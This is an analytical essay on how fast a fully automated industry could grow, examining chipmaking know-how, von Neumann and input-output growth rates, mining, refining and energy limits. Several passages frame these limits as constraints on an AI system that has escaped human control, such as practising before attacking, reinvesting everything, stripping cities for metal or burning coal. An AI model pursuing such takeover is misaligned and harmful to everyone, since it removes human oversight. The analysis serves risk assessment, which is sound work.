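Cotra expects AI to have learned the work by then. Her forecast assumes that companies automate physical and intellectual work at the same time, and she thinks they will train AI to do what a Taiwanese fab worker does because automating it would be profitable. Lee questioned how profitable it would be, since a company would save some salaries but its fabs might not run much faster. Cotra replied that the main gain would come from building more fabs, since TSMC can't keep up with the demand she expects from AI companies. Clara Collier, the interviewer,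 added that a shortage of trained people comes up whenever anyone discusses making more chips in America.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has since given some support to this view. According to Focus Taiwan, he worries that Taiwan's low birth rate will leave too few engineers and technicians. A company that expects a staff shortage has a strong reason to record what its workers know. But even a fully automated TSMC would have to wait for ASML's machines.

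Collier pointed out that the profit argument is also weaker further up the supply chain. TSMC might gain billions from automating its fabs, but a small firm that makes one type of valve may never find it worthwhile to train an AI on its methods. If the fabs need that valve, the small firm's knowledge matters as much as TSMC's. The general-purpose robots that Cotra expects could supply the physical skills, but not necessarily the firm's unwritten methods.

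Cotra's other reply is that she expects future AI to be much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. Even without prior training, it could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This is plausible, but feedback would be slow, because a wafer spends around three months in a leading fab. An AI that waited for finished chips before each correction would get about four rounds a year, or 24 in six years. It could learn faster by testing many variations at once and inspecting wafers partway through, as engineers do now, but it would be practising on equipment it might not be able to replace.

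AI Impacts argues that a cautious AI would therefore practise before it attacked anyone, and that people would notice an AI running its own chip factories more easily than they would notice it lying. A reader objected that the essay overlooks obvious ways for an AI to reduce these difficulties, such as learning on older chips, which are made with a more forgiving process. The objection is fair, but making older chips also requires tacit knowledge.

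Better data could narrow the disagreement. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain, recording which tasks people do and which machines do, and track how this changes over time. If her forecast is right, machines should take over more of the work within a few years. The small suppliers would be the most interesting part to map, because they have the weakest incentive to automate. Staff numbers alone could mislead, since the last few workers may be the ones who know how to deal with rare faults. A more useful measure would be how long a fab can run with nobody inside and nobody advising from outside.

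If AI helped new fabs match Taiwanese yields with far fewer visiting experts, that would suggest companies can capture tacit knowledge in data. If each new fab still needed hundreds of experienced people for a year or more, Lee's position would look stronger.

The most direct experiment would be to give an AI an idle production line for older chips, along with the manuals and a group of inexperienced workers who follow its instructions. Using human workers would separate the problem of knowledge from that of dexterity. If the line produced working chips within a year or two, it would seem unlikely that a lack of knowledge would make restarting the industry take decades. If it didn't, better robots alone would not be enough to restart it.

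## How fast an automated industry could double

If machines could do all of this work, including running the fabs, industry could expand without waiting for people to grow up and train. Its growth would depend on how quickly factories, mines and power stations could produce more of themselves. Von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest possible rate, and ordinary government statistics contain most of the necessary numbers.

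### The von Neumann growth rate

An economy that reinvests everything uses its output in three ways. Some goods go into making other goods, as iron ore goes into steel. Some replace equipment that has worn out, and the rest add to the equipment in use. In symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists how much each industry produces in a year. For each unit of an industry's output, A gives the goods it uses up, D the equipment it wears out, and B the equipment it must have installed. If the economy grows at rate g, its equipment Bx has to grow at the same rate, which takes gBx of new equipment a year. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g for which the equation can hold, and reaching it requires a particular mix of industries.

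Suppose an economy has only two industries, one making machines and the other making materials. Making a machine takes 0.4 units of materials. Making a machine or a unit of materials wears out 0.1 machines. To produce one unit a year, the machine industry needs 1 machine and the materials industry needs 2.

For every unit of machines, this economy must also produce 0.4 units of materials, so its total output is 1.4 units. Producing that much wears out 0.14 machines a year and requires 1 + (2 × 0.4) = 1.8 installed machines. The one new machine has to cover both replacement and growth:

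1 = 0.14 + 1.8g.

This gives g = 0.86/1.8, or about 0.48, and a doubling time of 1.45 years.

The doubling time depends more on how much equipment production requires than on how fast that equipment wears out. If machines never wore out, the doubling time would fall only to 1.25 years. If the plants ran twice as many hours, they would need half as many machines for the same output, and the economy would double in less than nine months. The doubling time also depends on the mix of industries. With too few mines and mills, some of the machine factories would stand idle until the economy had built more.

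### Binder's calculation for the United States

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* solves the same equation for 398 industries. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes data on what each industry buys from the others, what equipment and buildings it owns, and how quickly they lose value. Binder combines these data with a survey of how intensively factories operate. He also adds the roads, water systems and public power companies that private industry relies on, which raises the total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, except that robots and computers do the work of people.

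Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed tables like these, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he was right to within a couple of percentage points. But a self-replicating industry would differ from today's industry much more than the American economy of 1950 differed from that of 1945.

If labour were free and plants operated as they do now, Binder finds that the economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. If plants were staffed around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, the rate would be 0.85. If every machine ran every hour of the week, the rate would be 1.38, and the economy would double in six months. Binder expects plants run by robots to fall between the last two cases, because robots could do maintenance faster than people, but machines would still need to cool down and have their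 tools changed.

The next step adds the cost of robots and computers. The main calculation assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it works day and night at human speed. It also assumes that a server with eight AI chips, costing $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can do the thinking of about 130 workers. The 130-worker figure relies on the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which has a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. Adding these costs lowers the rate with around-the-clock staffing from 0.85 to 0.79.

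If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the rate would fall by over 40%, from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time would rise to a year and a half. Binder understates this effect in a later article, which says that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth. Today's robots are also closer to this more expensive case. They typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people, so each would replace roughly 0.4 to 1.3 workers instead of four, even if it never broke down.

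The result is not specific to the United States. With less detailed tables, free labour and current operating hours, Binder gets rates of 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan and 0.68 for France, compared with 0.54 for the United States on the same basis. Binder found no reliable data for China but, in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, expected somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour. This fits the model, in which robots can replace labour cheaply but equipment takes time to build.

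All these rates are for an economy already reorganised to grow as fast as possible. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today but 17.1% in the fastest-growing mix. Construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Most consumer goods and services shrink or disappear, because an industry that only copies itself does not need them.

### Delays and consumption

New equipment is useless until someone has delivered and installed it, and by then a fast-growing economy has become larger. In the two-industry example, suppose that each additional machine takes a year to enter service. The economy must then build enough for the size it will be a year later, and the equation becomes

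1 = 0.14 + 1.8g × e^g.

The solution is g = 0.34, so a one-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 1.45 years to 2.04.

Binder assumes shorter average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders install some materials near the end, so six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories take one to two years. If every building in the economy took about four years, as a leading chip fab typically does, the average wait for buildings would be two years. With that wait and half a year for equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46. Slow construction alone would therefore not bring growth close to today's rates.

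The table shows the effect of each adjustment, with each row including the adjustments above it. The allowance for mining and energy is rough.

| Adjustment | Growth rate, current operation | Doubling time | Growth rate, around-the-clock staffing | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
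| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The last row uses a standard economic model of how people choose between consuming now and having more later. Binder's article gives a simpler version, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. That figure seems to be based on a growth rate of about 0.83 per year, before any allowance for delays. Halving the delay-adjusted rate of 0.59 instead would give a doubling time of about 28 months, or slightly less, because delays reduce the growth rate less when growth is slower.

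The row without consumption is more relevant to loss of control, because an AI system that had taken over industry and wanted it to grow could reinvest nearly everything. A reader of Binder's analysis asked why anyone would want so much output, since an economy that doubled every month would need somebody to buy a car every other day. Another replied that the owners of automated factories would not need customers, because they could build weapons to keep up with a rival or remake the world to suit an ideology. The first reader thought these were special cases. The doubt about demand is reasonable for an economy under human control, but it has less force for one controlled by an AI system.

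### Getting there from today's industry

Today's economy is far from the fastest-growing mix of industries, so its first doubling would take longer. Binder models the transition separately, using a simpler table of 71 industries and a planner who divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while the number of robots made rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Electricity generation expands more slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment.

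Running existing plants around the clock would shorten the first doubling of energy production to 2.4 years if new equipment started working immediately. With realistic delays, it would take about four years. The model produces this growth while keeping people's consumption at its present level, but it assumes full automation from the first day and a planner who invests perfectly. Real investors would make mistakes and compete for the same machine tools, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first.

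In a simplified calculation, cutting investment in a fully automated sector tenfold adds less than four years to the time it needs to match the output of the existing economy. Suppose a country invests a fixed share f of its yearly output in the sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at g = 0.59 per year. After t years, the sector owns capital worth (f/g) × (e^(gt) − 1) years of national output. If it needs two years' worth to match the existing economy, it takes 4.3 years with an investment of 10%, 8.1 years with 1%, and 12 years with 0.1%.

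The formula implies that a fairly small group, or an AI system with a modest share of the economy, could eventually overtake everyone else if nobody stopped it. But it assumes that a tiny sector can grow as efficiently as a huge one. In the United States, 0.1% of output is roughly $30 billion a year, about the price of one leading chip fab. A sector of that size would have to buy its chips from others for years, and they could refuse to sell.

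### Forethought's estimates and the case for acceleration

Forethought reached a similar doubling time with much simpler arithmetic. Its research note divides an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and reorganises their firms. Forethought estimates that better individual work could double output, better management could triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again. Together these would increase output 12-fold, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

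That estimate seems too high for physical output. Some of the gap between ordinary firms and the best ones probably comes from better equipment or locations, which advice can't supply. Making ten times as much steel also takes about ten times as much ore, however well the workers perform. The first stage still matters because it needs no new robots and could begin as soon as AI can plan the work.

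In the second stage, robots replace the workers and begin to build more robots. Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. According to the note, American manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital. These figures must be in trillions, since a single leading fab costs more than $5.4 billion and BEA data put all private plant and equipment in the country at about $27 trillion. The error does not affect the ratio, which implies that factories take about 2.1 years to produce their own value. (The note also prints the formula upside down, but does the division correctly.)

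Forethought then adjusts this figure for slow construction and the cost of labour, which would lengthen the doubling time, and for factories running day and night, which would shorten it. It expects better management by AI to speed up growth by another factor of two to four, giving a doubling time of a year or less. Even without these adjustments, 2.1 years is too long by the note's own method, because continuously reinvested output compounds. A growth rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48, gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out wear and the mines and power stations that supply the factories, which Binder's tables include.

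The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would do six times as much work, because it would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour. A $100,000 robot would then earn back its price in five months. Building new factories instead of renting space in existing ones raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper design and management lower it to about one year. Forethought puts less weight on this method, which is sensible because no robot can yet do an average worker's job.

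The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks because the two sources are not independent. Forethought credits Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first method. The note's main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, although the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

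Forethought expects growth to accelerate because industries usually become more efficient as they produce more. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Its note collects estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve.

| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
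| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| The whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

The estimate for robots comes from an investment firm that did not publish its data. Forethought settles on a range of one to five doublings for each doubling of the growth rate. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate stays constant, the robot population would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, after ten doublings. If the growth rate doubled after every five doublings, the same growth would take 7.5 years. It would take 5.4 years if the rate doubled after every three doublings, and two years if it doubled after every one.

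Learning makes little difference to the first doubling or two, when people would have the best chance to respond, unless it is as fast as the unpublished estimate for robots. It makes a large difference to later doublings. But these learning curves come from industries that could buy ever cheaper machines and parts from one another. In a self-replicating industry, the essential supplier that improves most slowly could hold back the rest, as Forethought acknowledges.

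The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build other machines, perhaps doubling in days or weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later podcast, keeps the three stages and makes the case for doubling every week. These estimates rely on biological comparisons and technology that does not exist, so they provide little evidence about how fast the first robot factories could double.

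### Weak links

None of these calculations shows that full automation will happen, as Binder acknowledges. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that some work will stay human, which "may be right" but is a claim about technology. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, went further, writing that his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

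Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain why a few remaining human tasks could matter so much. They treat production as a chain of tasks, each a potential "weak link". The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can make up for another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even unlimited output of some tasks cannot replace a shortage of others. Their main calculations use σ = 0.3.

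Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

If AI took over half of all paid work in this way, the automated tasks' share of costs, s, would be about a third, and output would rise by less than a fifth. If AI took over tasks making up 95% of costs, output would rise about 3.6-fold, and after that it would grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining 5%.

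Binder reaches a very different number for almost the same case. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Imagine 100 workers who do 20 tasks, with five people on each. When machines take over 19 of the tasks, the other 95 people can join the five on the last one, and 20 times as much of it gets done. Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves the original five people alone on that task. So the gap between 3.6 and 20 comes mostly from whether the other workers can move. (Binder's model is otherwise the stricter of the two about weak links, because it has fixed recipes in which extra steel can never replace a missing motor.)

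Workers can easily move to the last task if it is carrying boxes, but repairing lithography machines would take a year or more of training from experts, and working at a mine in Chile would require going there. Binder's figure is therefore best seen as an upper limit for a given task, reached only after retraining. Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings, or about five years at the rate that includes delays, and Binder expects AI to have automated the final tasks by then. Until it does, an AI system would depend on the people doing them, however large its industry had become.

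The doubling time also depends on which tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate deal and rewiring a renovated building. Binder replies that doctors, lawyers and babysitters are irrelevant to how fast industry can copy itself. That is right for most of these examples, but factories do need skilled work in awkward places, such as rewiring. The most important weak links for how fast industry can double are repairs and the unwritten knowledge of chipmakers.

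Jones and Tonetti also simulate two futures. The first assumes that AI continues the broad pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Economic growth then rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite in the model around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

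These results depend on an uncertain estimate of how quickly past automation spread. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the gap for private business falls from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1. An error in these estimates would change their dates but not their general argument about weak links.

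Other economists think automation could advance fast enough to overcome bottlenecks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* agrees that bottlenecks matter, but finds that growth could still become explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly. Even then, explosive growth could take many decades to arrive if the feedback is only just strong enough to produce it. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it puts automation earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

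Jones and Binder are partly answering different questions. Jones and Tonetti estimate how long the last tasks might take to automate, while Binder starts once those tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti also forecast income, whereas Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because the price of machines would collapse as machines made more of them. An industry could therefore double its stock of robots every year while GDP grew much more slowly.

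Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring some of the risks forward, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. For example, somebody could use an AI that is superhuman at software to attack the financial system long before robots can run a steelworks.

### Parts that the tables hide

Binder's tables also may not show a shortage of one cheap but essential part, because they record flows in dollars and group millions of products into 398 categories. Measuring closure by mass has the same problem, since a robot's chips weigh almost nothing. The model also treats the United States as if it made everything it uses, but it buys its EUV lithography machines from the Netherlands.

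A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this objection about advanced chips, doubting that the world could double its output of them every year with current technology. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could offset long construction times by building more fabs at once. The reader still doubted that money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder conceded that he had not studied the question in detail and could have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector.

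If EUV capacity grew by 30% a year, as ASML's plans suggest, while the rest of industry grew at Binder's rate of 0.59, then after five years, or just over four doublings, there would be only a fifth as much EUV capacity per unit of industry. An automated economy might manage with less by using older chips in robots and saving the best ones for data centres. It might also expand lithography much faster than ASML plans to, since ASML is planning for ordinary customers and relies on human workers. But if it could do neither, growth would eventually slow towards 30% a year.

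Binder argues more generally that slow adoption or regulation would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, because if one country banned the robots, another could allow them and become far richer. This is plausible for steel and simple robots, which many countries could make. It is less convincing for advanced chips, because the few countries that control the equipment to make them could agree to hold back everyone else.

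## Ores and energy as limits on growth

A country that allowed robots while others banned them would still need metal and power. Arguments about scarcity often mix up whether the Earth contains enough of a material, how fast an industry could mine and refine it, and whether one country or one AI system could control the whole supply. The Earth contains enough of most metals for several doublings of industry, but mining and refining them quickly or controlling the whole supply would be harder.

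### How much ore there is

Reserves are the deposits that companies can mine profitably now. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes them as the companies' working inventory. Resources also include poorer deposits and sometimes undiscovered ones. The table uses the US Geological Survey (USGS) annual summaries *Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2026), *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), and *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026). Rare earths are a group of metals whose leading use is in strong magnets, including those in motors.

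| Material | Mined in 2025 | Reserves | How long they last at current output | How long they last if output grows at 0.59 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron (metal content) | 1.6 billion tonnes | 87 billion tonnes | 54 years | 5.9 years |
| Copper | 23 million tonnes | 980 million tonnes | 43 years | 5.5 years |
| Rare earths (as oxides) | 390,000 tonnes | Over 85 million tonnes | Over 200 years | Over 8 years |

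The last column assumes that mining grows as fast as Binder's automated economy, after allowing for delays. If reserves equal R years of current output and output grows at rate g, the reserves last ln(1 + gR)/g years. Larger deposits add little time. For example, world iron resources are over 260 billion tonnes, three times the reserves, but using all of them would add less than two years.

Reserves grow when prices rise or methods improve, so the metal would not run out on these dates. Flanagan reports 1.5 billion tonnes of copper in identified deposits and an estimated 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones, together five times current reserves. The practical question is how much more effort each tonne takes as the ore gets worse.

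### What poorer ores would cost

Copper ore mined in 1900 contained about 2% copper, and ore mined today contains about 0.5%. If the grade halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder therefore assumes that the capital needed per tonne rises in inverse proportion to the grade. He estimates that if the world's capital stock doubled, the copper grade would fall to 0.37% and each tonne would need 1.4 times as much capital as today. With five times the capital stock, the grade would be 0.25% and each tonne would need twice as much capital as today. With ten times the stock, the grade would be 0.15% and each tonne would need 3.3 times as much.

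If the economy grew tenfold, the capital needed to mine a tonne of iron would rise by a factor of at most 1.4, because the richest iron ores are only about twice as rich as the poorest. For dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets work at high temperatures, it would rise sevenfold.

Binder tested how much this matters by multiplying the capital that each mining industry needs and recalculating the growth rate. The baseline rate is 0.79 a year, which excludes delays and assumes that plants are staffed around the clock.

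| Industry with higher costs | Growth if it needs 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| All mining and drilling | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Binder considers it realistic that mining copper and similar metals would need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and that mining iron and other ores would need 1.5 times as much. He concludes that these increases together would lower the growth rate by about 0.02. That estimate seems cautious, since the effects in the separate tests add up to nearer 0.01. Metal mining has little effect because it is a small part of what an economy spends on building capital. Oil and gas have a much larger effect because they need far more capital.

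The estimate becomes unreliable after about three doublings. In rock with less than roughly 0.1% copper, most of the copper atoms sit inside ordinary silicate crystals rather than in separate mineral grains that a mill can sort from the rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. By Binder's figures, people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. Ten times as much capital with the same share of copper would therefore require another 7.2 billion tonnes, more than the 5 billion that Flanagan reports in known and undiscovered deposits.

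A growing industry would have to replace much of its copper with aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger, which is acceptable for most machines but awkward for a robot's fingers.

A reader of Binder's analysis calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver, which are important in electronics, from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. The reader accepted, however, that people would use less as prices rose. For gold, that seems to be enough to resolve the problem. USGS's *Gold* (2026) puts electrical and electronic goods at only 7% of consumption, and jewellery, bars, coins and central banks at 92%. If that 92% also went to electronics, the industry could use 14 times as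 much gold as it does now without opening a new mine.

Silver is a harder case because industry already uses so much of it. The price rose from $29 an ounce at the start of 2025 to over $53 in November, and the Silver Institute's *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year* (2026) reports a peak above $121 in January 2026. Solar manufacturers responded by putting less silver in their panels. According to USGS's *Silver* (2026), this helped keep industrial consumption flat while cars, electronics and power grids used more.

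### Mines, refineries and who controls them

The rate of mining is a bigger problem than the amount of ore. Doubling the world's copper stock would take about 35 years at the current rate, so doubling it in two years would require mines to produce about 17 times as much as they do now. A self-replicating industry could double with less copper, because it would not need to copy people's houses and cars. Even so, in Binder's fastest-growing economy, primary metals make up 11 times their current share of output.

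A large new mine commonly takes over ten years to go from discovery to first production, although much of that time goes to exploration, permits and finance. Construction alone usually takes two to four years. According to Tuck, one American company announced in December 2024 that it would restart construction of an iron mine and pellet plant in Minnesota, which it expected to open in early 2026.

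An AI system that ignored permits could skip some of this, but it would still have to build far ahead of demand. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, a mine that takes three years to build has to be sized for an economy nearly six times as large as when construction began. If mines took ten years, the factor would be about 365. Binder's depletion tests miss this problem because they make mines more expensive but not slower to open.

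Salvaged metal could let an AI system grow for a while before its new mines opened. The copper already in use equals about 35 years of mining, and much of it is in buildings and power grids. A system that no longer needed people could strip their cities for metal, though it would need refineries to make the mixed scrap usable.

Refining is more concentrated than mining. By Flanagan's figures, Chile mines 23% of the world's copper, while China mines 8% but refines nearly half. China's mines could supply at most an eighth of its refined output. The United States has large deposits but only two primary copper smelters, and its refined copper output fell by about 9% in 2025 because both were under maintenance. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, also argue that AI's mineral bottlenecks lie mainly in processing capacity and power equipment rather than chips.

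The rare earths used in magnets are the clearest case of concentrated supply. China mined 69% of the world's rare earths in 2025 and holds about half of the reported reserves. In 2023 it banned exports of the technology for processing and refining them, and in April 2025 it imposed export controls on seven of the metals, including dysprosium. The United States imports all the heavy rare earths it uses, including dysprosium. Several American companies were building refining capacity, but none produced commercial quantities steadily in 2025, according to *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026).

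A large robot population could need a substantial share of the world's rare earth output. Suppose that each robot contains 3 kilograms of magnets and that dysprosium makes up 3% of their mass. Ten million robots would need 900 tonnes of dysprosium. The metal occurs mixed with other rare earths, and Binder estimates that a producer would have to mine and process 50 to 100 times the mass it needs. Ten million robots would therefore require 45,000–90,000 tonnes of rare earths, or 12–23% of current world output, and a hundred million would require more than the world now produces. Motors that stay cool can use magnets without dysprosium. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets, so motors would be heavier or weaker.

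Binder's interview with Moorhouse covers why a scarcity of raw materials isn't a hard barrier to growth. That seems right for the planet as a whole, but an AI system that controlled only one country would need stockpiles, substitutes or willing trading partners. In China it would have magnets and refineries but too little copper ore, and in the United States it would have ore but too few refineries.

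### An energy budget for a million robots

To reach energy closure, an industry has to power the building and running of its machines and the construction of its next power plants. Binder's later work on energy uses figures of about 3.6 megawatt-hours per tonne for steel, 10 for copper and 21 for aluminium, most of which goes into smelting. Silicon for simple power switches takes about 18, and silicon for processors takes several times as much because it needs extra purification.

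An 80-kilogram robot might contain 40 kilograms of steel, 25 of aluminium, 5 of copper and 10 of plastic. Producing these materials takes about 0.8 megawatt-hours. If machining, batteries, magnets and chips bring the total to 4 megawatt-hours, a robot that draws 1 kilowatt, Binder's figure, would use as much energy in five and a half months of running. Over a three-year life it would use 26 megawatt-hours, far more than it took to make.

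In Binder's model, each robot replaces four workers, and one 12-kilowatt server does the computing for the equivalent of 130 workers. A million such robots would therefore need about 31,000 servers. If the robot population grows at 0.5 a year and each robot lasts three years, the industry must make 830,000 robots a year, 500,000 for growth and 330,000 as replacements.

Finally, the power plants themselves take energy to build. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If the payback time is T years, expanding the power supply at a rate g per year takes a fraction gT of its output. Solar panels have a payback time of about a year, so growing at a rate of 0.5 per year would take half of the electricity they produce.

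| Use | Calculation | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Running robots | 1,000,000 × 1 kilowatt | 1.00 gigawatts |
| Running servers | 31,000 × 12 kilowatts | 0.37 gigawatts |
| Making robots | 830,000 a year × 4 megawatt-hours | 0.38 gigawatts |
| Building solar plants | Half of the total | 1.75 gigawatts |
| Total | | 3.50 gigawatts |

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of power for computing. The robots and servers alone would use about 1.4 times as much, and the whole power budget is 3.7 times as much. Several countries could supply that from their existing grids.

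The total is probably too low, because it leaves out new mines, factories and servers. It also depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computing a worker's thinking requires. If that estimate were ten times higher, the servers would use more than three times as much electricity as the robots, and the total would rise to about 10 gigawatts.

### How power sources limit growth

The energy payback time T also limits the growth rate g, which has to stay below 1/T. If g reached 1/T, building power plants would take all the electricity. With a payback time of two years, growth would have to stay below 0.5 a year, even if robots, chips and factories took no energy to make.

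Binder estimated how quickly the whole economy could grow on different sources of power. These rates again leave out construction delays.

| Power source | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at current costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
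| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

The fossil economy starts fastest but could not stay on oil for long. Binder estimates that building a second copy of the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, or 19 to 27 years of production at today's rate. About 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable. Expanding the capital stock to five times its present size would take more oil than that. Gas would last until the stock was about eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last longer. Factories can already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel, but they would have to do so on a much larger scale.

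Binder thinks burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate, and expects a switch to other energy sources. Climate damage is a good reason for a human government to accept slower growth, but an AI system that had escaped human control and did not care about people might burn the coal anyway.

The solar figure is optimistic because it assumes only four hours of battery storage. The reader who suggested making liquid fuel from coal and gas also objected that this cannot provide reliable electricity, and Binder agreed. Solar without any storage gives a growth rate of 0.68, but that calculation assumes factories run around the clock, and without storage they would have to stop at night. Nuclear power avoids this problem, but plants are slow to build. If a plant takes six years, the average wait is about three years, and an economy growing at 0.5 a year becomes 4.5 times as large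 in that time. The real growth rate with nuclear power would therefore be well below 0.5.

In his later work, Binder calculates payback times from the same American industrial data, including the energy that suppliers use. An economy that ran entirely on solar power would take 1.6 years to generate the energy needed to build its power supply, which limits its growth rate to 0.64 per year. Steel mills produce the steel needed to build them in under three weeks, so power is the main constraint in a solar economy. Using the longer 1.6-year payback time in the budget for a million robots would raise the total from 3.5 to about 8 gigawatts.

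Binder then designs a solar system that would reproduce as quickly as possible. Ordinary panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. If the power supply doubles every few months, panels that last one year are enough. His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and contains two thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. Machines would unroll it over the ground and staple it down. Batteries made of iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium cables would carry electricity up to 1,000 kilometres.

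In about ten days, this system would generate as much energy as was used to make it. The minimum doubling time is 16 days once the energy and time needed to build its factories are included. With factories as capital-intensive as today's, doubling would take about a month, before counting delays. The panels would deliver roughly 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Before storage losses, meeting the 3.5-gigawatt budget would therefore take about 88 square kilometres of film weighing under 9,000 tonnes.

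Nobody has built such a system. Perovskite panels of this kind are not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, though that catalyst would need to last a year. Claude models helped design the system and estimated the weight and construction time of its factories. The calculation is good evidence that energy doesn't have to limit an industry to doubling once a year, but much weaker evidence that industry could double in weeks. Binder himself says that robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to speed up.

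Short-lived panels would also make an industry more fragile. A conventional solar farm could keep an AI's data centres running for decades with occasional repairs. If the panels lasted only a year, the AI would lose nearly all its electricity within a year of production stopping.

### Sunlight, copper and heat

Sunlight sets a very high ceiling on energy use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that people use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and concludes that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would increase the supply a hundredfold. But that estimate counts all the sunlight that hits the surface, at 500 watts per square metre, and panels convert only part of it. If panels produce 40 watts per square metre, as Binder expects, they would have to cover about 30% of the world's land, or 13% of its oceans,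 to increase the supply a hundredfold. Replacing fuel with electricity would reduce the area, since electric motors waste less energy than combustion engines.

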